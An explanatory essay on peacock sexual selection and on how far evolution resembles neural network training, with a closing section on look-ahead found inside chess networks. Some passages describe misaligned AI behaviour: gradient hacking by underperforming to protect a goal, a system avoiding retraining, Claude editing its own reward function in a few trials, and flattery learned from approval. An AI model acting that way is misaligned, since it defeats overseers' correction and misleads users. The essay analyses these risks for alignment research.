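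Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, simulated sexual selection under 324 combinations of settings, with 10,000 pairs of populations for each. Both populations in a pair followed the same rules and started out identical, with male ornaments at the best length for survival. Random changes in which genes got passed on could still drive them so far apart within a thousand generations that females from one would rarely accept males from the other, even when the populations had a thousand or more breeding animals. The simulations therefore support the claim that an objective need not determine what a creature selected by it will want.

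The preference has this freedom only because choosing does not reduce a female's survival or reproduction. CSHL Press' *Evolution of Female Preferences*, a set of textbook notes, explains that even slight selection on the preference itself would change the result. If choosy peahens lost a little time or took a few more risks, the population would move along the line of balanced combinations towards whatever preference gave females the most offspring. Mead and Arnold report that this sometimes means no preference and no exaggerated ornament. Other models in which choosing puts females at a disadvantage still allow runaway, or endless cycles in which the ornament grows and shrinks. When they reviewed the field, they found almost no measurements of this disadvantage in real animals.

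### The handicap principle

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that peahens prefer long trains because they are a burden, so a male who has survived with one must be in good condition. Theorists were scornful, and one published a paper called "The handicap mechanism of sexual selection does not work". In 1990 Alan Grafen showed with mathematical models that it could work, and the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith conceded that his own "cynicism was unjustified".

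The burden has to be heavier for weak males than for healthy ones. Suppose that a male who survives to breed gets two mates on average with a short train and three with a long one:

| | Survival with short train | Survival with long train | Expected mates, short | Expected mates, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy male | 90% | 80% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Weak male | 70% | 30% | 1.4 | 0.9 |

A healthy male does better with a long train and a weak one with a short train. Selection will therefore favour genes that grow a long train only in healthy males, and a peahen who picks the longest train will get a healthy mate. If a long train instead lowered every male's survival by the same ten percentage points, the weak male would expect 1.8 mates with it and 1.4 without. He too would do better with a long train, so peahens could learn nothing about a male's health from his train.

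Fisher's process and the handicap principle can operate together. Mead and Arnold say that treating them as alternatives is misleading, because female choice produces some genetic link between preference and ornament even when the ornament indicates quality. They also argue that selection for good genes may add only a little to the exaggeration, because it acts through a long chain from preference to ornament to overall fitness.

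### Do peahens prefer elaborate trains?

Petrie's team began watching the free-roaming peafowl at Whipsnade in 1987. Peacocks display together on a mating ground called a *lek*. On one lek of ten males, one bird had 12 of the 33 matings. According to Gadagkar, the number of eyespots accounted for more than half of the variation in the males' success. The researchers followed 11 peahens from arrival to mating, and ten chose the male with the most eyespots among those they had visited. They published these results in 1991. Petrie and Halliday later found a weaker correlation between eyespot number and mating success, of 0.475, among 27 males on four leks.

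A correlation can't show that peahens respond to the eyespots, because healthier males might have more of them and also be attractive for some other reason. So in the winter of 1989–90, Petrie and Halliday caught 22 males, clipped the 20 outermost eyespots off 11 of them, and handled the other 11 the same way without clipping them. They got two seasons of mating records for only six of the clipped males and three of the unclipped ones. To enlarge the comparison group, they added 12 males they had not caught that winter.

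The clipped males averaged 2.5 fewer matings than the year before, while the comparison group averaged 0.4 more. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 0.035 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have doubled it to 0.07. A bigger problem is that the three males captured in the same way but not clipped averaged two fewer matings, almost as large a drop as in the clipped males. Petrie and Halliday acknowledged that capture might have caused the decline but thought it unlikely.

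Later work makes their conclusion more credible. Milius reports in Science News that Petrie also found that males regained their mating success when she reattached the eyespots. Dakin and Montgomerie repeated the clipping in North America and again found that males who had lost at least 20 eyespots mated less (*Peahens prefer peacocks displaying more eyespots, but rarely*, 2011).

By then the subject was controversial. Takahashi, Arita and colleagues (2008) had studied peafowl at a Japanese park for seven years, and they titled their paper *Peahens do not prefer peacocks with more elaborate trains* in direct reply to Petrie's 1991 paper. Neither the number or symmetry of a male's eyespots nor the length of his train predicted whether he would mate. Successful males shook their trains at females more often, but according to a University of Maryland summary of the study, visits from females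 prompted the shaking, so it may have resulted from the females' interest. Takahashi and colleagues suggested that the train had once attracted peahens but no longer did.

Simmons recounts that Petrie and others replied that the density of eyespots might matter more than their number, and that the Japanese team might have had too few males. Roslyn Dakin defended the Japanese study against most of its critics in *Furious about eyespots* (Dakin, 2011), pointing out that its population of 70 to 100 birds was as large as those in earlier studies and that the team had recorded a couple of hundred matings.

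Dakin and Montgomerie's explanation reconciles most of the results. Nearly all intact adult trains have 165 to 170 eyespots, and most of the differences between males come from broken or lost feathers. Peahens seem to reject the few males whose trains are missing many eyespots, then choose among the rest by some other feature. Clipping 20 eyespots puts a male below the normal range, so it has an effect that observers would rarely see in an unmanipulated flock.

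Nobody has established what that other feature is. One candidate is the blue-green ring of the eyespot, because males with more iridescent rings tend to mate more. Live Science's *Not Impressed* describes a study in which Jessica Yorzinski of Purdue University recorded where peahens looked during courtship. The peahens looked mostly at the lower part of the train and rarely at the male's head or anything above it.

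In *A long tail of truth and beauty*, Singh and Jagadeeshan (2025) examined museum specimens and found that the feathers grow in alternating rows of 10 and 11. They argue that this pattern prevents males from differing by just a few eyespots, except as they add rows with age. Only a handful of their specimens had an intact feather base, but if they are right, *G* is close to zero for eyespot number. In that case, a preference for more eyespots could hardly drive further change today, although it might have done so in the past.

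*Explaining sex* (2025), a critique of sexual selection, notes that British studies of peafowl tend to support the usual view that the train is an adaptation for attracting females, while studies elsewhere tend not to. It goes too far in asserting that peacock researchers have abandoned this view. Singh and Jagadeeshan still hold it, and the clipping results are hard to explain if peahens ignore the train.

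### Does the train cost much, and do the chicks benefit?

Darwin thought it beyond doubt that a long train made peacocks easier prey for a "prowling tiger-cat". He was guessing, and measurements have since shown that the train hinders movement less than he imagined. The biologist Graham Askew put a detached train in a wind tunnel and found that it doubled the drag on a peacock. But overcoming drag takes only a tiny part of the power a peacock needs to take off, and birds with and without trains put about the same power into their ascent. Growing the train takes about 3% of a male's daily energy. Thavarajah, Tickle and colleagues (2016), in *The peacock train does not handicap cursorial locomotor performance*, measured the oxygen peacocks used and found that the train didn't impair their movement on the ground.

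The train may not be very conspicuous to predators either. *How conspicuous are peacock eyespots and other colorful feathers* (2019) models the vision of mammalian predators with only two kinds of colour receptor. These predators probably can't distinguish the train from green vegetation, even though its colours stand out strongly to peafowl.

Records of deaths conflict on whether a long train is dangerous. Foxes killed five of the males in Petrie's study, and four of the five had failed to mate in the previous season, although two-thirds of the males had mated. The dead birds also had shorter trains than the survivors, as Zahavi would predict. In Japan, however, the males that predators took had longer trains. Five deaths are too few to settle the matter, but the Japanese result is the more direct evidence that a long train can be dangerous.

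Other evidence suggests that the train reflects a male's condition. When Whipsnade reduced its flock, Petrie's team examined 17 dead males and found that those with longer, heavier trains had more fat for their weight. In tests of the immune system, males with longer trains had stronger responses, but males with larger eyespots had weaker ones.

Petrie (1994), in *Improved growth and survival of offspring of peacocks with more elaborate trains*, tested whether chicks benefit from having a father with a more elaborate train. She put each of eight males in a pen with four randomly chosen peahens, then had the eggs incubated and the chicks reared under the same conditions. Chicks whose fathers had larger eyespots tended to be heavier at 84 days, and more of them were alive after two years.

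Random pairing rules out the explanation that the best males got the best mothers. But the peahens could see their mates, and Dakin cites later experiments in which altering a male's eyespots changed how much peahens put into their eggs. Some of the chicks' advantage may therefore have come from their mothers' response to the train rather than from their fathers' genes. The result supports the handicap account, but with only eight fathers it is far from settling the question.

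### What each account supports

A peahen doesn't seem to pursue reproductive success itself. Cutting eyespots off a male's train doesn't change his genes, but peahens then mate with him less. They respond to the look of the train, or to something else that the cutting damages. The look of the train, like the sweetness of food, is a proxy for reproductive success.

Under the handicap account, the train is a proxy for a male's quality that still works. Peahens who follow it get healthier chicks, and selection keeps their taste tied to real quality as long as weak males can't grow a full train. The link might fail in a park where keepers fed every male so well that even the weak ones grew splendid feathers. On this account, the peacock supports only the modest claim that selection can produce a want for a proxy.

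Under runaway selection, the peahens' preference stops tracking health even though their surroundings haven't changed. A male's value as a mate depends on what other peahens like, so the preference reinforces itself. Someone who knew only which trains were best for survival would predict the wrong length. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's use of the train as an example of something hard to foresee.

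The peacock's train fits less well with the idea that selection produces creatures whose wants work against the objective. In Lande's basic model, long trains make males less likely to survive, but a peahen's taste for them doesn't change how many offspring she has. A mate with a long train also gives her sons that other peahens will like.

Biologists disagree about which account to treat as the default. *Darwin Versus Wallace* (2022) sets out the case for Lande's kind of model, which would put the burden of proof on anyone who says a preference tracks quality. The evidence from peafowl is weak on both sides, so neither account should be taught as the established explanation of the train.

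### A preference that shapes its own selection

Lande and Arnold write that an established mating preference becomes "a selective force in its own right". Some AI researchers worry about a similar possibility, called *gradient hacking*, in which a network that had acquired its own goal could influence gradient descent so that training preserved that goal. It might, for example, perform worse whenever training shifted it towards a different goal, so that the shift looked like a mistake.

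*Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?*, a post on LessWrong, answers no, because no agent directs the peacock's evolution. Peahens don't choose long trains in order to protect their taste from natural selection. The post still finds a resemblance. A male with a shorter train might be more agile, but selection can't favour that advantage if peahens won't mate with him. The post concludes that something much like gradient hacking might arise without any scheming, because training improves a system by small local steps. It acknowledges that gradient descent has no population of mates, and that natural selection is probably much noisier.

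One reader replied that peahens might be choosing sensibly, because a daughter inherits the vigour of a father who survived with a huge train but doesn't have to carry one herself. The preference would then be useful rather than a hijacking of selection, but only if the train does reflect vigour, as Zahavi proposed.

The positive feedback in a runaway comes from the genetic link *B*, which forms whenever choosy females mate with the males they like. It doesn't require peahens to choose whatever is best for their sons. Another reader couldn't see where the feedback would come from. If every peahen likes a train of a certain length, the reader argued, sons with that length will be the most popular. Since survival favours shorter trains, a peahen should do best by choosing a male whose train is slightly shorter than that, which would pull the preference back. This is a good objection when females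 have a fixed favourite length, and Lande's condition is very hard to meet in that case. It doesn't work against open-ended preferences, because there is no favourite length at which the population could settle.

The post advises developers to make the outside pressure on a system stronger than any pressure the system can exert on its own training. Lande's model gives a rough idea of what that would mean for peafowl. With *G* at 1 and *B* at 0.2, trains run away when *w* is 10, because *G*/*w* is only 0.1. If more predators reduced *w* to 4, *G*/*w* would rise to 0.25, above *B*, and the same peahens' preference would stabilise.

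Ordinary gradient descent has no obvious counterpart to *B*, since it adjusts a single network against a score that the network doesn't set. Reinforcement learning comes a little closer, because the system's actions affect which situations it learns from, but the reward still comes from outside. The nearest parallel to the peahen would be a model that rated its own answers and then trained on the ones it rated highest. A slight bias in its ratings could then make the favoured kind of answer more common, and perhaps strengthen the bias too. Regular checks against an outside standard would limit this effect, as predators limit the peacock's train.

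## How far does natural selection resemble the training of a neural network?

Natural selection has produced many wants, including the peahen's taste for showy trains. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on simpler examples in their predictions about AI, such as a squirrel's urge to hoard nuts and a person's taste for sugar. Both wants spread because they helped animals reproduce, yet neither is a desire to reproduce. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems wants that differ from the training objective in the same way.

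### Squirrels, sugar and sucralose

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on a book's companion website, describes how squirrels probably began hoarding. Those with a slight instinct to hide nuts were slightly more likely to survive the winter, so the instinct spread. Selection could produce this simple urge much more easily than a desire only to pass on genes. A squirrel with that desire could, in principle, store nuts as part of a plan to stay alive until the spring mating season, but it would need a brain that understood winter, food, mating and the links between them. Its ancestors had to get through the winter long before such a brain could evolve.

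An animal's urge can work even if it is crude. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a few studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hid. They also report that beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced. The beaver finding counts against their own guess that beavers try to stop leaks by whatever means work.

Genes that linked the taste of sugar to an existing pleasure system were likewise easier for natural selection to find than genes that gave people a concept of nutrition and made them care about it. Sweetness was a proxy for nutrition, which was itself a proxy for having offspring. Sucralose now gives people the sweet taste without the calories.

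*IABIED Book Review*, a review on LessWrong, describes how the book applies this to machines. The book's example is a hypothetical chatbot called Mink, whose developers train it to delight users so that they keep paying. Mink ends up preferring strings of gibberish, which are about as different from a delighted user's messages as sucralose is from ripe fruit.

Selection and training both act on behaviour rather than motives, so either can produce a motive that is only a proxy for the objective. The examples of squirrels and sugar give a reason to expect such proxies, which is that each process keeps whichever motive is easiest to develop from what already exists, and a simple cue such as sweetness is often easier to develop a motive around than the objective. This reason is the part of the argument most open to dispute, because it might hold for genes but not for networks.

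### From adaptations to learned optimisers

The biological half of the argument draws heavily on *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, in which the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) described organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection can only spread inherited traits that worked well enough in the past, so it cannot respond to one animal's predicament. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients. If their sense of taste adjusted to maximise fitness, they would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

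An organism that executes adaptations can also be maximising fitness, just as Deep Blue pursued high-scoring positions by executing instructions. As with the engine and its queen, we can find out what a behaviour aims at by changing the circumstances. People still eat cheeseburgers when doing so no longer helps their fitness, which is evidence that the behaviour doesn't aim at fitness.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, worked out the parallel for machines. They define an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well by a standard represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it searches for nothing, so it isn't an optimiser. Gradient descent is one, because it searches through possible parameters. If the network it produces also searches through possible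 actions or plans, that network is a *learned optimiser* (the paper's word is "mesa-optimiser"). There are then two objectives:

θ* = the parameters θ that maximise *O*_training(π_θ)

π_θ = the behaviour π that maximises *O*_network(π | θ)

The programmers choose *O*_training, but nobody chooses the standard by which the network picks its actions, *O*_network. Training affects *O*_network only through the behaviour π_θ, so *O*_network only has to lead to good behaviour on the training data.

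Suppose developers train an agent in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so the agent might learn to pursue either, and the developers will find out which only when they paint the doors blue. Similarly, a cleaning robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner will do a good job until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

Training may not favour one objective over another even when the data contain enough information to tell them apart. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and a reward that arrives when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward depends on the lamp. But a system that wants to press the button and a system that wants the light will both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same reward.

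Hubinger and colleagues use evolution mainly to explain these concepts. They note that plants only carry out routines that selection has chosen, whereas human brains plan. In a footnote, they write that they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, but call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, proof that such a thing can happen. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the analogy much more heavily.

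### Two update rules

Gradient descent and natural selection do follow similar rules. For one parameter *w*, and for the average value *z* of a trait that both sexes have, the changes are

change in *w* = −η × (slope of the error)

change in *z* = *G* × (slope of log fitness)

The second equation is the general form of Lande's rule for the peacock's train. The genetic variance *G* corresponds to the step size η, so selection changes a trait faster when inherited differences between animals are larger.

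Selection follows the slope without calculating it, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose a network has two parameters. Increasing the first raises the error at a rate of 2, and increasing the second lowers it at a rate of 1. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent lowers the first parameter by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.1.

Mutation and selection can take the place of gradient descent here. Each mutation moves one parameter, chosen at random, up or down by 0.1. If it changes the error by *d*, it survives with probability 0.5 − *d*. A mutation that lowers the first parameter survives 70% of the time, and one that raises it survives 30% of the time. For the second parameter, a mutation that raises it survives 60% of the time, and one that lowers it survives 40% of the time. Averaged over the four possible mutations, the first parameter falls by 0.01 and the second rises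 by 0.005. This average change is in the same direction as the gradient descent step and a twentieth of its size.

With *n* parameters, the average step is 10*n* times smaller than gradient descent's, so for a billion parameters it is ten billion times smaller. Real populations do better, because many animals carry different mutations at once and sex combines the successful ones. Still, each mutation changes the animal in only one direction, while gradient descent uses the slope in every direction to choose its step.

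The match also requires mutations to be tiny and equally likely in every direction, and fitness to depend on the same things throughout. In nature, what counts as fit changes with the climate, other species and the population itself, as when peahens acquire a preference. This is more like AlphaZero's training against itself than training on a fixed set of examples.

Natural selection and gradient descent follow similar rules but change very different things, so a motive that is easy to reach through one may not be easy to reach through the other.

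### A small genome and a large network

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four letters and so holds two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares add that selection could learn only a few bits per generation, and that gradient descent learns far more from a thousand batches of text than selection does in a thousand generations.

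A genome of that size can't specify every connection in a brain. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this bottleneck may have favoured learned optimisers, because a general planning method is a compact way to produce a lot of suitable behaviour. Gradient descent sets each parameter directly, so a large network has more room for memorised behaviour, like the routes learned by the driver without a map.

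Yudkowsky and Soares draw a pessimistic conclusion from the same difference. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends. They argue that genes that made people real friends were a simple way to achieve this, because no genome could hold a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. A network has room for such a guide, so they expect that gradient descent would not produce human-style friendship even in a copy of our ancestors' surroundings.

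This may be right, but it weakens their argument from sugar. People evolved to rely on crude cues partly because selection had so little room for anything better. If gradient descent is less biased towards simple solutions, it should also be less likely to produce a system that relies on a crude cue when the training data separate that cue from the objective.

Developers also choose the objective and the data, which nobody did for our ancestors. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* argues that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it, so developers may be rewarding a proxy from the start. Developers can also test a network, look inside it and train it again, though the LessWrong reviewer warns that a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to avoid retraining, just as many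 people would refuse a treatment that made them care only about their genetic fitness.

### Did evolution or upbringing give people their values?

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that natural selection is the wrong process to compare with training. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe.) Selection shaped the brain's structure, learning rules and rewards, but people acquire their values by learning within a lifetime. At a conservative estimate of two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection makes one. Pope thinks no sensible developer would copy this arrangement, which would mean building an inner learner whose training signal left out human values, giving it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and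 never intervening.

Pope also rejects the usual reading of contraception, in which evolution trained humans in one environment and they now misbehave in another. A person who grows up in a modern city learns from modern rewards. Pope sees this as a second training run with a fresh copy of the system, so he thinks the difference between ancient and modern people is weak evidence of how one trained system will act in new conditions.

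Whether he is right depends on what we count as the trained system. Selection trained the genome, which does now operate in conditions it wasn't selected under. But a finished network keeps what it has learned, which makes it more like an adult brain than a genome. Pope's comparison is therefore closer, although proxies can still arise. The pleasure of sweetness is inherited, and a child who learns from that pleasure comes to want sweets. An AI that learns from an imperfect reward could similarly come to want whatever earned the reward.

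The LessWrong reviewer replies that a common way of training chatbots also has two levels. Developers first train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to score well with that model. The reward model corresponds to the reward circuitry that people inherit. The structure is similar, but unlike evolution, developers fit the reward model directly to judgements they care about and can replace it within a training run.

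### Is fitness the objective at all?

Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) raises a more basic objection. Sotala argues that selection favours particular traits at any given time and may favour others later. Fitness measures how strongly it favours them. We should therefore expect evolved minds to pursue the traits that were under selection, and people do this whenever they try to meet a biological need. *Concepts of fitness and selection*, a paper in the philosophy of biology, supports this view of fitness. It discusses four definitions and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

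Zack Davis makes a similar point in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI. Hardly anyone would say that a farmer who breeds cows for milk is really breeding them for fitness, even though the cows that give more milk have more calves. The optimist says that, by the same standard, evolution trained people to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease, and largely succeeded.

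If we describe the target as "eating sweet things" instead of "fitness", our love of sugar counts as a success, but the facts about sucralose don't change. Developers care about the gap between what they hoped for and what they got, so if training on users' approval favours flattery, they won't be much reassured that the chatbot learned exactly what training favoured. Sotala's description is still more useful for prediction, because it focuses on the behaviour that the training data actually reward. Davis's optimist thinks aliens watching early humans could have predicted that civilised people would care about sex, sugar and fun.

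Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He calls humans a success for evolution because, measured by copies of genes, our species has done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separates two claims that such arguments tend to conflate. The first is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. The second, which he admits is more controversial, is that the future would not be very good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that we value fitness. Cannell's figure doesn't refute the first claim, because a population can grow while its members want food, safety and children rather than copies of their genes. It is evidence against the second, because a loose match between wants and objective has so far produced a great deal of what selection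 favours. But we don't know whether this will last as people gain more control over reproduction.

### "Reward is not the optimization target"

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. Many people assume instead that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is mostly processing information about rubbish at that moment, so training strengthens its ability to recognise, approach and pick up rubbish. The robot may later work out that the button delivers reward. But if it wants rubbish in bins, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead.

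Turner proposes testing whether a system is a *reward optimiser* by letting it choose between reward without the finished task and the finished task without reward. A reward optimiser reliably takes the reward.

He uses evolution only as a counterexample to the argument that training must produce systems that want reward because it selects for high reward. By the same reasoning, selection for genetic fitness would have produced animals that want genetic fitness, and it didn't. A single counterexample can refute a general rule even if evolution and training have little else in common, so this use of evolution is much safer than using it to forecast what AI systems will want.

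It also shows that a want can differ from the training signal without being the wrong want. The robot wants rubbish in bins, as its trainer hoped, rather than button presses.

Turner restricts the essay to methods that directly strengthen rewarded actions. Critics answer that people and capable AI systems also plan by predicting rewards, which could lead them to pursue reward itself. Turner has since given up one argument, that a system early in training doesn't know about reward and so can't start to seek it, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though still not the default. In support, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into changing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

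### Wolves, dogs and hens

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He prefers to compare training to animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably keep those traits across the present range of human behaviour, and might lose them only at abilities far beyond ours.

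Dogs are the encouraging example, since many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Later writers add that developers have better tools than breeders. Developers using gradient descent don't have to wait for a useful mutation or a new combination of genes, as breeders do. Davis's optimist doubts that anyone could breed an animal to speak perfect English, and points out that developers can supply billions of examples of exactly the behaviour they want. A language model can also learn a concept such as "what people want from a companion", which no dog's genome contains, though it could understand the concept without caring about it.

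Selective breeding can also go wrong, as Davis's pessimist points out. When experimenters selected insects for small subpopulations, the insects ate larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. The optimist replies that these results surprise only people who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. That may be true, but the developers of a large AI system have far more to think through than a hen breeder does.

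A MIRI employee compares a danger in training neural networks to the colour of tigers. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection never acted against a colour that people find conspicuous. Developers likewise can shape only the features they think to check, and a network may vary in many ways they don't check. The employee also mentions bulldogs and pugs, which developed breathing problems as breeders selected for their looks. These dogs are a weaker example, because the breeders could hear the wheezing and might have selected against it.

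Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has argued that competition between companies and armies already subjects AI systems to natural selection, which tends to produce selfish and deceptive creatures. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems vary, inherit features from earlier versions and succeed at different rates, but they argue that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness (Boudry 2025, *The Selfish Machine*). They compare AI development to domestication. Biologists call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, while AI systems are fully domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release.

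Boudry grants that domestication has limits. After thousands of years, cattle and pigs still struggle when someone tries to kill them, because breeders never removed their wild ancestors' instinct for self-preservation. He also agrees with Hendrycks that letting superintelligent AIs compete and reproduce without human control would be dangerous.

Boudry and Friederich give a good reason not to expect AI systems to be selfish simply because animals are. Their argument does less to rule out mistaken proxies, since a breeder can decide which hens reproduce and still end up with aggressive birds.

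### Would a second training run give the same wants?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI's preferences might be so sensitive to the details of training that two runs would produce different ones. Similarly, they think evolution would almost certainly not produce human values again if it restarted from something like a jellyfish.

People often argue that the results of training are unpredictable because vastly many networks fit any set of training data, and only a few of them want what the developers intended. *IABIED Book Review* sets out the standard reply. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, and almost all of them are useless for predicting an eleventh. The same counting would imply that large networks can't handle new examples, but they usually can. Training favours simple functions rather than picking at random from everything that fits, and these functions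 tend to occupy broad regions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the error.

Other results suggest that training is fairly regular. In 2018 Draxler and colleagues found that they could gradually change one trained network's parameters into another's while keeping the error low throughout. In 2022 Moschella and colleagues found that separately trained networks can represent information so similarly that one can use another's representations without further training. Davis mentions a network trained on modular arithmetic, the kind used to tell the time. Researchers found that it had learned a real method for modular addition.

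This is good evidence that training is not wildly chaotic, but it mostly covers data on which the right want and the wrong one lead to the same behaviour. Two networks could both have low error in mazes with red doors and then head for different things when the doors are blue.

A regular outcome can still be a bad one. People all over the world like sweet things, but the taste for sugar is still a proxy. In the maze, "reach something red" may be simpler than "reach a door", so a preference for simple functions could produce the wrong want every time. But developers have a much better chance of correcting a fault that appears every time. They can find it in a small, harmless model, train the next one with doors of many colours, and check whether it still heads for red.

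### Wants, and wrong wants

The comparison with evolution supports two conclusions that can be true or false separately. One is that trained systems will have wants at all, and the other is that those wants will be the wrong ones. The differences between selection and training affect them unequally:

| Difference from natural selection | Effect on the case for wants | Effect on the case for wrong wants |
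|---|---|---|
| Training sets every parameter, with no small genome in between | Weakens it, because stored habits can do more of the work | Unclear: less need for crude cues, but also for real friendship |
| A finished network is more like an adult brain than a genome | None, since adults want things | Weakens the case for an extreme mismatch |
| Developers choose the objective and the data | Little, unless they keep the tasks narrow | Weakens it where the data separate the proxy from the objective |
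| Developers can test and retrain | Little | Weakens it for faults that the tests reveal |

Evolution shows that an unguided process can produce creatures with wants, but not that such processes usually do, since plants have thrived without planning anything. Careful guidance makes little difference to whether a system has wants, since a well-trained sheepdog wants things as much as a wolf does. The case for wants in AI therefore depends mainly on the tasks people set and how many unforeseen obstacles those tasks contain. Hubinger and colleagues expect fewer learned optimisers if developers train systems on narrow tasks, or if they build the search in by hand, as DeepMind did for AlphaZero.

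Whether optimisation produces the wrong wants depends heavily on how it is guided. Nobody was trying to make humans care about genetic fitness or checking along the way whether they did. Human evolution therefore shows that optimising a system for a score need not make it want that score, but it is a poor guide to how often developers will fail to instil the right wants when they choose the data, test the results and try again. Selective breeding is more relevant because people guide it, and its results are mixed, including both friendly dogs and bullying hens.

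## What has been found inside networks trained on games?

Comparisons with squirrels and hens can only suggest what training might produce in a network. With a network that plays a game, researchers can look inside. They know the rules, can set up any position, and can read or overwrite every number the network computes while choosing a move. These numbers, called *activations*, change with each position, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training. Researchers can therefore check whether some activations represent an outcome, and whether changing them changes what the network does.

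### Chess without a search

Stockfish and AlphaZero look ahead with search procedures that people wrote. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a team at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to play without such a procedure. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations, so the searching was done when the training data was produced instead of during each game. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a similar network and credits DeepMind's with grandmaster-level strength. This second network also responds to small details of a position. In one example, it pushes a pawn to trap White's rook when a white pawn blocks the rook's retreat, but not when the white pawn is missing.

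A network that plays this well without a search might have stored so many patterns that it never needs to consider future positions, or training might have produced some look-ahead inside the network.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Leela Chess Zero, an open engine similar to AlphaZero. The researchers removed the engine's search and studied only the network that proposes moves, which has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see which squares matter at each layer.

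From 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. They count each side's turn as a move, so the rook's is the third. If the network merely recognised the knight move as a familiar pattern, h4 shouldn't have much effect on its choice.

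They tested this with *activation patching*. They made a copy of each puzzle with one small change, such as an extra piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice. Then they ran the network on the original puzzle while replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered copy. Patching the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. They compared this with the effect of patching other squares, leaving out the first move's destination and the square they had altered. Patching the most sensitive of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

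Transformers pass information between positions through components called *attention heads*. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting only that link to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on information about its destination. Interventions of this kind had an equally large effect in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the same information in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

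Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a fact from a network's activations. It identified the third move's destination 92% of the time on the trained Leela and 15% on an untrained copy, so the probe wasn't simply solving the puzzles itself.

This is strong evidence that Leela's network looks ahead in hard tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does so in every position, and they followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether it compares alternatives.

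Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied that question using 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Disrupting the square where the second option's follow-up would land often made the network more likely to choose the first option, as one would expect if it weighs the two against each other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the trace of the seventh was faint. He could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, partly because the same attention heads respond to certain arrangements of squares wherever those arrangements come in the sequence.

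A model's written plan is much weaker evidence. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines language models that learned noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning and explain their moves in words. In one explanation, a model counted two noughts and one empty square on a board with one nought and six empty squares, yet its move was optimal. The paper concludes that the model probably responds to features of the prompt rather than searching ahead. The model evidently didn't need an accurate plan in this case, but good moves are easy to find in noughts and crosses, so this doesn't show that written plans never affect a model's moves.

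### Plans that researchers can redraw

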